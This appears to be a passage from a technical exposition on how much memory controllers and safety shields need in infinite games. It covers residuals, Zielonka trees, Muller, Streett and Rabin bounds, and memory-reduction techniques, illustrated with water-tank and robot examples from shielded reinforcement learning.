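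The count of 602 comes mostly from the construction, which stores the tank's level even though the shield can read it. The shield needs six states rather than two because it must interfere as little as possible. This difference grows with the time the valve must keep each setting. If that time were 30 seconds, a maximally permissive shield would need 60 memory states, while one that only alternates between filling and draining would still need two. But the two-state shield allows only one action at every step, so it controls the tank completely and there would be no point in training an agent behind it.

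### Why two is the right number

In *Playing Safe* (2014), Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn proved a general result that explains both. The journal version, *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2024), first separates two kinds of game that are both called safety games. In a classical safety game, the rule is a set of forbidden edges in the graph, so the position shows everything that matters and a positional strategy is enough. The product game above is of this kind. In the more general kind, the rule is a set of forbidden sequences of colours, stated without reference to any graph, and the controller plays on a graph that doesn't include the automaton's states. The tank is of this kind if the position shows only the water level.

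Their theorem concerns the second kind. For any safety specification that a finite automaton can recognise, the memory needed to win is

the size of the largest set of non-empty residuals in which no residual contains another.

As before, "needed" means needed in the worst case over all graphs. For specifications that finite automata cannot express, the same formula holds on graphs where each vertex has finitely many outgoing edges.

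For the tank, let each state's name also stand for its residual. Every continuation acceptable in O1 keeps the valve open for at least two more seconds, so it is also acceptable in O2, and everything acceptable in O2 is acceptable in O3. The closed states behave in the same way. The residuals form two chains:

O1 ⊂ O2 ⊂ O3 and C1 ⊂ C2 ⊂ C3

No residual in one chain contains a residual in the other. For example, O3 allows the valve to be open for the next second and then close, which C3 forbids. C1 allows the valve to be closed for the next two seconds and then open, which O3 forbids because the valve would have been closed for only two seconds. A set in which no residual contains another can include at most one from each chain, so the largest such set has two residuals.

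A whole chain needs only one memory state because moves that win from a vertex under a smaller residual also win under any larger one. The continuations they produce are acceptable under both. The memory can therefore hold a stand-in that is contained in the true residual. At each vertex, Colcombet and colleagues keep only the smallest residuals from which the controller can still win. None of these contains another, so there are never more of them than the theorem's number. After each move, the controller updates its stand-in and, if necessary, replaces it with a smaller one that is still winning at the new vertex.

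On the tank, this proof by itself produces a strategy of filling and draining. At levels 3 to 95, the smallest winning residuals are O1 and C1, so one memory state means "treat the valve as just opened" and the other means "treat it as just closed". In the first state, the controller keeps filling the tank. At levels 96 and 97, O1 no longer wins, so O2 replaces it. At levels 98 and 99, O3 replaces O2, and the controller closes the valve. It then drains the tank in the same way down to level 1.

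For the lower bound, Colcombet and colleagues build a game in which the environment first produces one of K histories whose residuals are pairwise incomparable. All K histories end at the same vertex, where the controller chooses one of K branches, one for each history. On the branch for history i, the environment can play continuations that are acceptable after history i. For each other history j, at least one of these continuations is unacceptable after j. Only the branch that matches the history is safe, so the controller has to remember which history occurred.

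The bomb rule depends on the past, but its three non-empty residuals form a single chain. By the theorem, a robot that can obey the rule at all can therefore do so with a positional strategy. At each cell, it assumes it has already been on a bomb for the longest time from which it could still escape. A maximally permissive shield needs all three states to let the robot linger when there is time. Colcombet and colleagues show that a controller never needs memory for counters of this sort on graphs with finitely many edges per vertex, as long as an update never makes the lower of two values overtake the higher. With a limit of a million, the automaton has about a million states, but a positional strategy is still enough for the controller.

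Other rules need a lot of memory even for safety alone. Suppose a robot may enter any of k rooms but must never visit all of them. The residual depends on the set of rooms visited so far, and neither of two different sets of the same size contains the other. The number of memory states needed is the number of ways to choose half of the rooms. For ten rooms, the specification has 1,023 non-empty residuals, and a winning strategy can require 252 memory states.

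These are still worst cases over all graphs, and a particular environment can need much less memory. The timing rule for ten independent valves has about 60 million residuals. The largest set of these in which none contains another has about 9.2 million, because there are 1,024 ways to pick a chain for each valve and each choice contributes 8,953 incomparable combinations. On some graph, a controller therefore needs about 9.2 million memory states. For ten separate water tanks, 1,024 states are enough, because the controller can fill and drain each tank on its own with one bit per tank.

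Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues wrote a program that uses a SAT solver, a general search tool for logical constraints, to build a smallest memory structure for a given regular safety specification. Their memory reads only the colours of the edges, so it can need more states than the theorem's number. The valve rule needs no extra states, because the valve's last setting already identifies the chain. The program finds a smallest memory for a controller that has to win, but it doesn't produce the shield with the fewest states that leaves an agent room to learn.

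### What the learner has to see

The shield's states also matter for the agent's learning, because the convergence guarantee for shielded learning applies to the larger MDP that combines the environment and the shield. For a post-shield, Alshiekh and colleagues' argument also requires a fixed rule for replacing forbidden actions. The rule may be random and may depend on the environment state, the shield state and the agent's ranking of actions, but its probabilities must not change over time.

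In the tank, an agent that observes only the level doesn't see the larger MDP's full state. At 50 litres, choosing "close" sometimes closes the valve and sometimes has no effect, depending on a clock the agent can't observe. The process it sees is no longer Markov, so the standard convergence theorems don't apply, although learning may still work in practice. If the agent also observes the valve's history, the theorems apply again, but it must learn about 585 situations instead of 99.

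That number is too high as a measure of the difficulty. The shield allows more than one action only in C3 at levels 2 to 93 and in O3 at levels 4 to 97, which is 186 of the 585 pairs. In the other 399 it allows only one, but the agent still has to estimate how much future reward those pairs lead to.

The extra situations come from the timing rule rather than the shield. The rule refers to the past, so the best policy that obeys it may need the valve's history with or without a shield. Varricchione and colleagues prove a matching result for their masks, which are pre-shields defined by formulas about the past. Among the policies that obey a mask, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current environment state and the mask's memory.

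Alshiekh and colleagues give two conditions under which the agent can ignore the shield's state altogether:

- The specification is an invariant, a rule about the label at each single step, so its automaton has one state and an error state.
- The latest label determines the state of the abstraction.

The shield then needs only one state besides the error and paradise states. The shield prevents the play from reaching the error state, and the play never reaches the paradise state if the abstraction is correct. The larger MDP therefore has the same states as the original one, and it looks like an ordinary environment to the agent. The tank satisfies the second condition but not the first. The shorter version that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018 keeps the conclusion but leaves out the two conditions. An agent that has finished training doesn't need to observe the shield either.

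When the agent does need the shield's state, the encoding matters. Varricchione and colleagues criticise shields because the automaton, and with it the MDP in which the agent learns, can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Their mask stores one truth value for each subformula, so the agent's input grows only linearly with the length of the mask's formulas. This helps a neural network, which takes the truth values as separate inputs, more than a table, which needs an entry for every combination that occurs. But Varricchione and colleagues don't solve a game, so whoever writes the formulas has to plan ahead by hand. The limits 93 and 4 in their version of the tank come from the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solved.

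Recent papers disagree about whether the larger state space slows learning. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that its shielded process has more states and actions than the original MDP, and so may converge more slowly than leading methods without such a shield. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) argues the opposite for environments that the agent can't fully observe, because the shield's running estimate of the state gives the agent a compressed history that it would otherwise have to learn to extract. Both effects are plausible, and which one is larger probably depends on whether the history also helps to predict rewards.

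The experiments don't settle this. Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents on the water tank reached an optimal policy much faster than unshielded ones, so any slowdown from the additional states was smaller than the speedup from the shield. But they didn't compare agents that could observe the shield's state with agents that couldn't. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports fast learning, in grid worlds where the agent has to avoid lava or a pursuer. These rules are invariants, so the shield adds no history for the agent to observe, and we can infer little from the results about shields that have to remember past events.

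At least one shield design has to hide some information from the agent. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that draws conclusions about the environment from measurements while it runs. The agent's state includes the remaining safety budget and a record of which measurements are still unused, but not their values. If the values were included, the agent could pick the measurements that make a risky action look safe, and the shield's guarantee would no longer hold.

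## Memory needed to win under parity, fairness and Muller conditions

The memory needed to win under a safety rule depends on how the rule's residuals contain one another. Büchi, parity, Streett and Muller conditions are prefix independent, so each has a single residual, and comparing residuals can't show how much memory they need. The amount still varies widely. A robot that has to keep visiting two rooms needs two memory states, while one that has to answer ten call buttons fairly can need more than three million.

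In 1997, Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz found the exact number of memory states needed to win under every Muller condition (*How Much Memory is Needed to Win Infinite Games?*). Their result also covers parity and fairness conditions, because each can be rewritten as a list of good sets of colours. According to Horn's *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (2009), the earlier general upper bound came from Gurevich and Harrington, who proved in 1982 that n! memory states (n! = n · (n − 1) · … · 1) are always enough for n colours.

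The table also includes Rabin conditions. A Rabin condition is the negation of a Streett condition. It has k pairs of sets, and a run is good if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often.

| Condition | What k or n counts | Memory states needed in the worst case | Source of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | (any range of numbers) | 1 | Dziembowski and colleagues |
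| Rabin | k pairs | 1 | Dziembowski and colleagues |
| Several Büchi conditions at once | k marked sets | k | the tree rule of Dziembowski and colleagues |
| Streett | k pairs | k! | the same rule, worked out below |
| Request-response | k pairs | at least "k choose k/2", at most k · 2^k | the argument given below |
| Muller | n colours | at most n!; for some conditions at least (n/2)! | Horn for the upper bound, Dziembowski and colleagues for the lower |

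### Latest appearance records

Dziembowski and colleagues use a simple game to show how fast memory can grow. In each round the environment names one of n letters, and the controller answers with a number from 1 to n. The controller wins if the highest number it uses infinitely often equals how many different letters the environment names infinitely often. This is hard because the controller can never tell which letters the environment has stopped naming for good.

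A latest appearance record, a device that Gurevich and Harrington took from McNaughton, solves this problem. It is a list of all the letters with the most recently named letter first. When the environment names a letter, the controller answers with the letter's current place in the list and then moves the letter to the front. Here is a short run with three letters:

| Environment names | List before | Controller answers | List after |
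|---|---|---|---|
| c | a b c | 3 | c a b |
| a | c a b | 2 | a c b |
| c | a c b | 2 | c a b |
| b | c a b | 3 | b c a |
| c | b c a | 2 | c b a |
| b | c b a | 2 | b c a |

Suppose that from now on the environment names only b and c, each infinitely often. Then a stays in third place and the controller never answers 3 again. It answers 2 infinitely often, because the letter in second place stays there until the environment names it. So the highest number it answers infinitely often is 2, which is correct. If the environment names m letters infinitely often, they end up in the first m places, and by the same reasoning the highest number the controller answers infinitely often is m.

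The list works for every Muller condition. A colour recurs if it appears infinitely often in the run. Each time a colour appears, let h be its place in the list and let S be the set of colours in the first h places. The largest h that occurs infinitely often is the number of recurring colours, and when h takes that value, S is exactly the set of recurring colours. The step gets the number 2h if S is one of the condition's good sets, and 2h − 1 if it isn't. The run satisfies the Muller condition exactly when the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. This turns the Muller game into a parity game on a larger graph, whose positions include the list. Parity games have positional winning strategies, so the list is all the memory the controller needs, and n colours have n! possible orders.

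In the letter game, every winning strategy needs at least n! memory states. Dziembowski and colleagues prove this by induction, assuming that the game with n − 1 letters needs (n − 1)! states. For each letter x, if the environment never names x, the assumption implies that the strategy's machine contains a loop of at least (n − 1)! states on which the environment names all the other letters. The controller can't answer n anywhere on this loop, because the environment could repeat it forever and only n − 1 letters would recur. The loops for two different letters can't share a state, because the environment could then alternate between them and name all n letters infinitely often while the controller never answered n. The machine therefore has n separate loops of at least (n − 1)! states each, or at least n! states in total.

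The graph of this game has only 2n positions. With ten letters, that is 20 positions and 3,628,800 memory states. (The letters and the numbers are all colours, so the game has 2n colours. This is why the lower bound in the table is (n/2)! rather than n!.)

However, the order of ten letters fits in 22 bits. Dziembowski and colleagues point out that a set of small machines running side by side, one for each place in the list, can carry out the strategy. They prove that such a set stays polynomial in size whenever a Turing machine can check the winning condition in space polynomial in the number of colours. Finding a concrete condition that requires a set of more than polynomial size would have solved what was then a major open problem about circuits.

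### The Zielonka tree

The letter game is a worst case over all Muller conditions, and most conditions need less memory. To find the exact amount of memory a given condition needs, Dziembowski and colleagues use a tree that Zielonka had introduced. A set of colours is good if the condition lists it and bad otherwise. The root of the tree is the set of all colours. The children of each set are its largest non-empty subsets of the opposite kind, meaning those that no other such subset contains. A branch ends at a set that has no such subsets.

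The next step is to give each set a number, starting from the leaves:

- A leaf gets 1.
- A good set gets the sum of its children's numbers.
- A bad set gets the largest of its children's numbers.

The root's number is the number of memory states that the condition requires.

Casares, Colcombet and Lehtinen (2022), in *On the size of good-for-games Rabin automata*, use an example with the colours a, b and c and the good sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {b}:

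- {a, b, c} is bad and gets max(1, 2) = 2.
  - {a, b} is good and gets 1.
    - {a} is a bad leaf and gets 1.
  - {a, c} is good and gets 1 + 1 = 2.
    - {a} is a bad leaf and gets 1.
    - {c} is a bad leaf and gets 1.

Winning under this condition therefore requires two memory states, because of the set {a, c}. If the colours are rooms and the robot can win only by visiting both a and c infinitely often, it has to remember which of them comes next. With a and b, it needs no memory because it can keep heading for b, and both {b} and {a, b} are good sets.

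The numbers add up at a good set because the controller has to deal with its bad children one after another. While dealing with a child B, the controller tries to reach a colour outside B. Where it can force this, a positional strategy is enough. From the other positions the environment can keep the play inside B, and there the controller follows a winning strategy for the part of the tree below B. When a colour outside B appears, the controller moves on to the next child. If it keeps moving on forever, no bad child contains all the recurring colours, so they form a good set. If it stays with B forever, the strategy for B wins. The controller has to remember which child it is dealing with and the memory state of that child's strategy, which gives the sum.

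At a bad set, the controller has to win through one of the good children. The graph splits into regions, each with one good child as its goal, and the play can change region only finitely often. The current position determines the region, so the controller can reuse the same memory states in every region. The number it needs is therefore at most the largest number needed for any one child.

The tree rule gives most of the table:

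- For parity, the highest number in a set decides whether it is good. Each set has at most one child, so the tree is a single chain and the number is 1.
- For Rabin, a good set never has two children. If the union of two bad sets satisfied a Rabin pair, it would contain a colour from the pair's first set and none from its second. One of the two bad sets would then contain that colour and would satisfy the pair by itself. So the union of bad sets is bad, each good set has at most one largest bad subset, and the number is again 1.
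- For k Büchi conditions at once, the set of all colours is good. Each child consists of the colours outside one of the marked sets and is a leaf. The sum is k, unless some of the conditions are redundant.
- For k Streett pairs, the set of all colours is good and has k children, each of which lacks the response of one pair. The only child of such a set lacks the request of that pair as well, which leaves a Streett condition with k − 1 pairs. The number for k pairs is therefore k times the number for k − 1 pairs, so it is k!.

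Fairness between rooms requires the robot to remember an order of the rooms. A game adapted from Dziembowski and colleagues' lower bound shows why. In each round, the robot announces an order of the k rooms and the environment picks a position j. The robot then visits the room at position j, and a visitor may press the button in that room or a later one.

The robot can win as follows. When the environment picks place j, the robot keeps the first j − 1 rooms where they are and puts the next of the remaining rooms in place j. Let i be the lowest place that the environment picks infinitely often. From some point on, the rooms before place i never change, and nobody presses their buttons. The other rooms take turns in place i, so the robot visits each of them infinitely often.

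If the robot never announces some order, the environment can win. It compares each announced order with the missing one and picks the first place j where they differ. A visitor then presses the button in the room at place j of the missing order. Let i again be the lowest place that the environment picks infinitely often. The room at place i of the missing order gets infinitely many calls, but the robot visits it only finitely often. The robot therefore has to announce all k! orders. Since it makes every announcement from the same position, it needs a separate memory state for each order.

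### Worst-case graphs and ordinary ones

These bounds are tight, meaning that the stated number of memory states is enough in every game the controller can win, and some game requires that many. Most graphs are not like the announcement game. If the robot can reach every room from anywhere, whatever the environment does, it can satisfy all k Streett pairs by visiting the k rooms in a fixed cycle, which needs at most k memory states. For ten rooms, that is at most 10 states instead of 3,628,800.

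Dziembowski and colleagues prove their exact result using worst-case graphs that are about as large as the memory needed to win on them. They left open whether their memory bound stays exact if the graph's size must be polynomial in the number of colours. Horn found smaller worst-case graphs, but in 2009 the question was still open except for special cases such as Streett conditions.

How colours are attached to the graph also matters. Casares (2021), in *On the Minimisation of Transition-Based Rabin Automata*, considers the condition that at least two of n colours recur. The root of its tree is good and has n single colours as children, so the number of memory states needed is n. A game with n doors requires this many. The controller picks a door, and behind door i the environment shows any colour except i. If the controller never picks door j, the environment can show colour j every time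 and win, so the controller has to use every door, which takes n memory states.

In this game, the controller's moves have no colour. Casares proves that two memory states are enough if every move in the graph has a colour. For each of its positions, the controller chooses one colour that it can produce with a single move. In one memory state it produces this colour, and in the other it follows a positional strategy for reaching a different colour. A model in which some moves have no colour can therefore need n memory states where a fully coloured one needs two.

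### Memory that reads only colours

The tree rule assumes that memory updates can depend on the position in the graph. A specification automaton reads only the labels of the run, so if a shield uses one as its memory, the relevant number is the size of colour-only memory, called chromatic memory.

Casares illustrates the difference with the condition that exactly two of n colours recur, where n is at least three. The root of the tree is bad, its children are the pairs of colours, and each pair has two single colours below it. The tree rule gives 2. The controller can tell from its position which pair to aim for, so its memory only has to record which of the two colours comes next.

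A memory that reads only colours needs n states for this condition. If it reads the colour i over and over, it ends up in a loop of memory states. Suppose the loops for two colours i and j share a state m. Then there is a graph where the memory reaches m just as the controller has to choose between two cycles. One cycle shows only i and the other only j, and the length of each brings the memory back to m. The controller is in the same position with the same memory every time, so it always takes the same cycle. Only one colour recurs and the controller loses, although it could have won by alternating. The n loops must therefore be separate, which requires at least n states. This many is also enough, because the memory only has to store the latest colour.

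This argument builds a different graph for each memory that is too small. Casares joins these graphs into a single game and lets the environment choose among them in its first move, so that every such memory fails in the same game.

Casares also proves that, for every Muller condition, the colour-only number equals the number of states of the smallest deterministic Rabin automaton for that condition. Given the tree, deciding whether this number exceeds a given limit is NP-complete, but computing the number for memory that reads positions takes only linear time.

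Casares and colleagues found that the memory needed, when it can also read the game position, equals the number of states of the smallest good-for-games Rabin automaton for the winning condition. When such an automaton runs alongside a game, the controller resolves its nondeterministic choices and can use the current position to do so. For some families of conditions, the good-for-games automaton grows linearly with the number of colours while the deterministic one grows exponentially. A shield built from a deterministic automaton can therefore be exponentially larger than one whose memory also reads the position.

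### Where the memory goes in a parity game

A parity game can be won without memory, but synthesis tools usually solve the game on pairs of a graph position and a state of the specification's parity automaton. To follow the resulting strategy, the controller has to run the automaton, so the automaton's states are its memory.

Using a deterministic parity automaton as memory can take much more memory than the specification requires. Casares and colleagues note that the smallest such automaton for a Muller condition has one state for each leaf of the Zielonka tree. When the good sets are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b}, it has three states, although two memory states are enough. If exactly two of ten colours must recur, the parity automaton has 90 states, a deterministic Rabin automaton needs 10, and a controller that can read its position needs 2.

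The largest gap in the table is for Rabin conditions. If each of the 2k sets has its own colour, the tree for k Rabin pairs is the tree for k Streett pairs with good and bad exchanged, so both have k! leaves. With ten pairs, the smallest deterministic parity automaton for either condition has 3,628,800 states. The worst-case graph for Streett requires exactly that much memory, so translating to parity adds none. For Rabin, one memory state is enough on every graph, and all the other states come from the translation.

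Solving the Rabin game directly avoids the translation, but Emerson and Jutla proved that deciding who wins a Rabin game is NP-complete. The time needed to find a strategy is separate from the memory needed to play it. Parity games also need one memory state, but they are probably much easier to solve. Whichever player wins a parity game has a positional winning strategy that can be checked quickly. Deciding the winner is therefore in both NP and coNP, as *Lasso Games* (2026) notes.

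Algorithms that solve parity games in quasi-polynomial time, slightly more than polynomial, have existed since 2017. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasi-polynomial algorithms that also cover mean-payoff games, which are decided by long-run average reward, and stochastic games, which include chance moves. The best running time may already be lower. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that in November 2026 OpenAI settled whether linear programming has an algorithm whose number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the numbers in the input. Researchers have long known ways to turn parity games into linear programs, though not by an ordinary polynomial-time reduction. A faster algorithm would shorten the computation of a shield but would not change how much memory the shield needs.

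### Request-response and the general case

The tree rule doesn't cover request-response conditions, because a single request that never gets its response violates the condition. A simple strategy gives an upper bound on the memory these conditions need. The controller tracks which of the k requests are open (2^k possibilities) and keeps a pointer to one of the k pairs. The pointer moves to the next pair if the current pair's request isn't open, or as soon as its response arrives. Every request gets its response exactly when the pointer moves infinitely often. This is a Büchi condition, which needs no further memory, so k · 2^k states are enough.

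The same argument as for safety games gives the lower bound. The environment opens half of the k requests and moves to a fixed position, where the controller picks a path that gives exactly half of the responses. Nothing more happens after that, and the controller wins only if the responses match the open requests. It therefore has to remember which half is open, and there are "k choose k/2" possibilities.

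For ten request-response pairs, the memory needed is between 252 and 10,240 states. This is far below the 3,628,800 for ten Streett pairs, even though the request-response condition is stricter. So if the environment allows the stricter guarantee, requiring it can give a much smaller upper bound on memory than requiring strong fairness.

In *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives*, Casares and Ohlmann recently gave the first method for computing the exact memory required for any omega-regular condition, based on a special form of parity automaton. Previously, no algorithm was known even for open omega-regular conditions, where every winning run is certain to win after finitely many steps. *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words* (2025) also describes a 2023 theorem by Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove that a specification is omega-regular exactly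 when a single finite automaton can serve as memory for both players in every game, whatever the graph.

The memory a controller needs also depends on whether it must satisfy all of its conditions or only one. Kopczyński conjectured that if prefix-independent conditions need no memory separately, then a controller that only has to satisfy one of them needs none either. Kozachinskiy found a counterexample with conditions that are not omega-regular, but Casares and Ohlmann report that the conjecture is true for omega-regular ones. There is no such rule for a controller that has to satisfy all of them. A single Büchi condition or Streett pair needs only one memory state, which means no memory, but k Büchi conditions together need k states and k Streett pairs together need k! states. A designer can therefore give a controller alternatives without increasing the worst-case memory, but each added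 requirement may increase it.

### Randomised strategies

If winning with probability one is enough, random moves can replace memory, as they do for the robot in the corridor. Horn worked out how much memory they save for every Muller condition. The tree rule still applies, except that leaves directly below the same good set count as 1 together instead of 1 each. In the memory state for these leaves, the controller moves randomly, and with probability one the play eventually reaches, for each leaf, a colour outside it.

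For k Büchi conditions at once, all the children of the root are leaves, so randomisation reduces the number of memory states needed from k to 1. For the good sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {b}, it reduces the number from 2 to 1. Horn's main example, with four colours, needs four memory states without randomisation and two with it. In general, a randomised controller can win without memory exactly when every good set in the tree has at most one child or only leaves as children.

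Randomisation does not reduce the memory a controller needs for Streett conditions. Horn proves this for any condition that counts a run with no recurring colours as good. Strong fairness does so, since the robot has no obligations if people stop pressing buttons. A robot with k Streett pairs may therefore need k! memory states even if it randomises.

The memory saving also depends on which parts of the strategy are random. In Horn's construction, the controller randomises both its moves and its memory updates. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (Cristau, David and Horn, 2010) notes that nobody had proved or refuted the same bound for strategies that randomise only their moves. Randomising only the initial memory state saves no memory. A post-shield that draws its replacement actions at random but updates its state deterministically randomises only its moves, so Horn's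 smaller bound may not apply to it.

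## Shrinking the game graph before computing a strategy

The memory bounds are the number of states in the smallest winning strategy for the worst-case graph. A synthesis algorithm may return a different winning strategy, which can need exponentially more memory than the smallest one for the same game.

The usual procedure first expands the game graph with a memory structure, so that each position pairs a vertex v with a memory content s. The memory records enough about the past to replace the original winning condition with a simpler one, such as Büchi or parity. The procedure then solves the expanded game to get a positional strategy, which becomes a finite-state machine on the original graph. Finally, it minimises this machine by merging memory states that lead to the same moves from then on.

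Minimisation preserves the machine's behaviour, so if the strategy reacts differently to two histories, even for no good reason, the minimised machine must still distinguish them. Another winning strategy might treat the two histories alike, but the algorithm has already discarded it before minimisation begins.

### Merging memory contents first

In *Memory Reduction via Delayed Simulation*, Gelderie and Holtmann add a step between expanding the game and solving it. They treat the expanded game as a deterministic automaton that reads a play of the original game and accepts it exactly when the controller wins. Two memory contents s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every vertex v, the automaton accepts the same continuations from (s₁, v) as from (s₂, v). The algorithm merges equivalent contents, turns the smaller automaton back into a game and solves that. The reduced game has the same type of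 winning condition, and the controller wins exactly the same plays as before.

The equivalence has to hold at every vertex because the merged memory must still run alongside the original graph. If s₁ and s₂ are equivalent and the play moves from v to v′, the two updated contents accept the same continuations at v′ but may differ at other vertices, so they need not be equivalent. When they are not, the merged memory has several possible updates. Gelderie and Holtmann put the memory contents in a fixed order and always take the smallest.

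They credit the method to a 2007 paper by Holtmann and Löding, which applied it to request-response conditions and to conditions that depend only on which vertices a play visits at all. Their own paper covers request-response and Streett conditions. In *Memory and delay in regular infinite games* (2011), Holtmann covers several classes of conditions and says that most practical cases need far less memory than the worst-case games.

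### The delayed-simulation test

Comparing the accepted continuations directly is difficult once liveness is involved, so Gelderie and Holtmann use a stricter test called delayed simulation. For a Büchi condition, the test runs the automaton from both states on the same continuation. Whenever either run visits a marked state, the other must visit one at the same moment or later. If this holds for every continuation, either both runs visit marked states infinitely often or neither does.

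The test can miss possible merges. If one run visits a single marked state and the other visits none, the automaton rejects both, but the test still keeps the two states apart.

For deterministic Büchi automata, the test is easy to compute. The algorithm marks every state whose successors are all marked, and repeats this until nothing changes. The accepted runs stay the same, because a run through a newly marked state always reaches an originally marked one soon afterwards. The algorithm then minimises the result as if it were an ordinary finite automaton. If the expanded game's automaton has n states, this takes time O(n · (log n)²). Solving the resulting Büchi game takes O(n² · log n), so the extra step adds relatively little time.

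For parity conditions, the second run must match each colour in the first run with one that is at least as good for the controller, where colours rank from high even numbers (best) to high odd numbers (worst). The algorithm therefore has to store the most important colour not yet matched. In the simplest version of this test, a bad colour in the first run can also clear the stored colour, and merging states by that version can change which runs the automaton accepts. Gelderie and Holtmann use a variant in which only a good colour in the second run clears it. They give a running time of O(n² · c) for n states and c colours, since the test has to track pairs of states together with the stored colour.

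### From 2^k memory states to one

In their request-response example, the robot is the controller, and there are 2k + 1 request-response pairs, two for each of k floors and one extra. A visitor walks through the k floors and presses either the left or the right call button on each. The robot then passes through k floors, entering either the left or the right room on each, and reaches a service desk, which the play revisits forever. The desk answers every open call, so the robot wins whatever it does.

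Like the general strategy for request-response conditions, the standard translation into a Büchi game stores the open requests and a marker that cycles through the request-response pairs, staying at each open request until its response comes. The expanded game visits an accepting state each time the marker returns from the last pair to the first.

If, on every floor, the robot enters the room where the visitor pressed the button, the marker keeps moving and completes its cycle as the robot reaches the desk. If the robot enters a wrong room, the marker stays at the unanswered call until the robot reaches the desk, and the next marked state comes several moves later. Both plays visit marked states infinitely often, so both are winning.

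The usual way to solve a Büchi game is to compute an attractor. The algorithm starts from the marked states to which the controller can keep returning. It then adds the positions from which the controller can force a visit to them in one move, then in two moves, and so on. The resulting strategy gets closer to a marked state with every move, so it always takes the fastest route. In the example, the fastest route copies all k of the visitor's choices, so the robot has to remember them. The strategy needs at least 2^k memory states, and minimisation can't merge any of those because each sequence of choices leads to a different sequence of moves. The extra memory only makes the robot reach marked states sooner, which a Büchi condition doesn't require as long as it visits them infinitely often.

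Merging equivalent memory contents before computing a strategy removes the problem. In the expanded game, every path from every position eventually reaches a marked state. The marking step therefore marks all positions, so all memory contents are equivalent and merge into one. The reduced game is played on the original graph, and every positional strategy wins it.

The algorithm must still build the expanded game before shrinking it. With ten floors there are 21 pairs, and the standard translation defines about 88 million (2²¹ · 21 · 2) memory contents. The running times above are polynomial in the size of this expanded game, which is exponential in the number of pairs. The method therefore reduces the size of the final controller much more than the computation needed to produce it.

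Gelderie and Holtmann's Streett example has a similar layout, except that the play returns to the start after each round. Its memory is an index appearance record, which orders the pairs by how recently each got its response and adds two pointers. With three floors and seven pairs, there are 7! · 7 · 7 = 246,960 memory contents. In the parity game, every round ends with the highest colour. That colour is even, so again every play wins, and merging leaves one memory content.

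The 2^k lower bound for the standard route is weaker in the Streett example, because it assumes a strategy that never visits an odd colour. Such a strategy has to copy the visitor's choices, since each wrong room produces an odd colour. But a strategy can visit odd colours and still win, because a higher even colour follows in every round, and a parity solver might return a strategy that does this. The blow-up therefore depends on which solver the engineer uses, whereas in the request-response example it follows from the standard algorithm itself.

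### What merging does to a safety shield

For a safety shield, the natural memory is the specification automaton. Merging two of its states is harmless if they have the same residual, meaning that the same continuations are acceptable from both. Let q₁ and q₂ be two such states and m any state of the abstraction. A strategy that satisfies the specification from (q₁, m) also satisfies it from (q₂, m), so either both positions lie in the winning region or neither does. After any action and label, the two successors again have equal residuals. The shield therefore allows the same actions in both positions:

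λ(q₁, m) = λ(q₂, m)

A maximally permissive shield stays maximally permissive after the merge, and its final size is the same whether the merge comes before or after solving the game. Early merging helps in the request-response example because the solver would otherwise choose a needlessly complicated strategy. But a maximally permissive safety shield keeps every safe action, so the solver has no strategy to choose, and the lists of safe actions depend only on the specification and the abstraction. Merging early still makes the game smaller and quicker to solve.

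A post-shield must choose an action whenever it replaces a forbidden one. If that choice depends on the automaton state, two otherwise identical shield states can behave differently. The shield avoids this if its choice depends only on the list of allowed actions, for instance if it always takes the first allowed action in a fixed order.

Merging by residuals leaves one state per residual, which means six states for the water tank's timing rule. A shield can sometimes use fewer states and still allow every safe action, because blocked actions never occur. Suppose a robot must not be in the lift during a fire alarm if it last visited wing A, or during a burglar alarm if it last visited wing B. These two histories have different residuals, but either alarm can sound at any moment, so the shield has to block the lift in both cases. It therefore doesn't have to record which wing the robot visited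 last, and one state is enough.

Finding merges of this kind is still easy. Two shield states can merge if they give the same list of allowed actions and each allowed action and label leads from them to states that can also merge. Actions not on the list can't occur, so both states have the same missing transitions, and ordinary minimisation works on the remaining ones.

Shrinking the shield is harder if it also uses the fact that some observations never occur. The reduction of the water-tank shield from 602 states to six relies on this fact. When the valve has been open for a long time, the next reading can be 10 litres if the level is 11 litres, but not if it is 50. A shield that had to detect the impossible reading would need to store the level. The six-state shield doesn't need to, because its response to a jump from 50 litres to 10 doesn't matter.

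Supervisory control, a branch of control engineering, has a close counterpart to this problem. A supervisor disables events in a system, called the plant, so that the plant obeys a specification. Engineers may replace it with a smaller supervisor as long as the plant behaves the same under both. According to *What Information Really Matters in Supervisor Reduction?* (2016), Su and Wonham proved that finding a supervisor with the fewest states is NP-hard. They also gave a polynomial-time reduction algorithm that doesn't always reach the minimum but has done well in many case studies.

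### Giving up safe actions for a smaller machine

After these merges, a shield can only get smaller by forbidding some safe actions. *Small Strategies for Safety Games* (Neider, 2011) gives an algorithm that looks for small strategies of this kind. *Applications of Automata Learning in Verification and Synthesis* (Neider) gives a simple example of how much smaller the strategy can get. A controller moves round a ring of n positions. Action a always takes it to the next position. Action b does the same at the last position but loses anywhere else. The controller can't see its position and has to work it out from the actions so far. To allow b whenever it is safe, the controller has to count up to n. If it never allows b, an automaton with two states describes the strategy for every n, and one of those states only rejects forbidden actions.

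(Neider considers the Gelderie–Holtmann approach unsuited to safety games, because a positional strategy already has only one memory state. That is correct when the controller can read the whole position. A shield usually has to keep track of the specification automaton itself, so it does have states to merge.)

Finding the smallest such automaton is NP-complete. In Neider's proof, the environment picks one clause of a logical formula with n variables, and the controller has to play n truth values that satisfy the clause. This is easy for a machine that can store the clause, but a machine with n + 3 states can't, so it must play the same truth values every time and wins only if they satisfy every clause. A winning machine with n + 3 states therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

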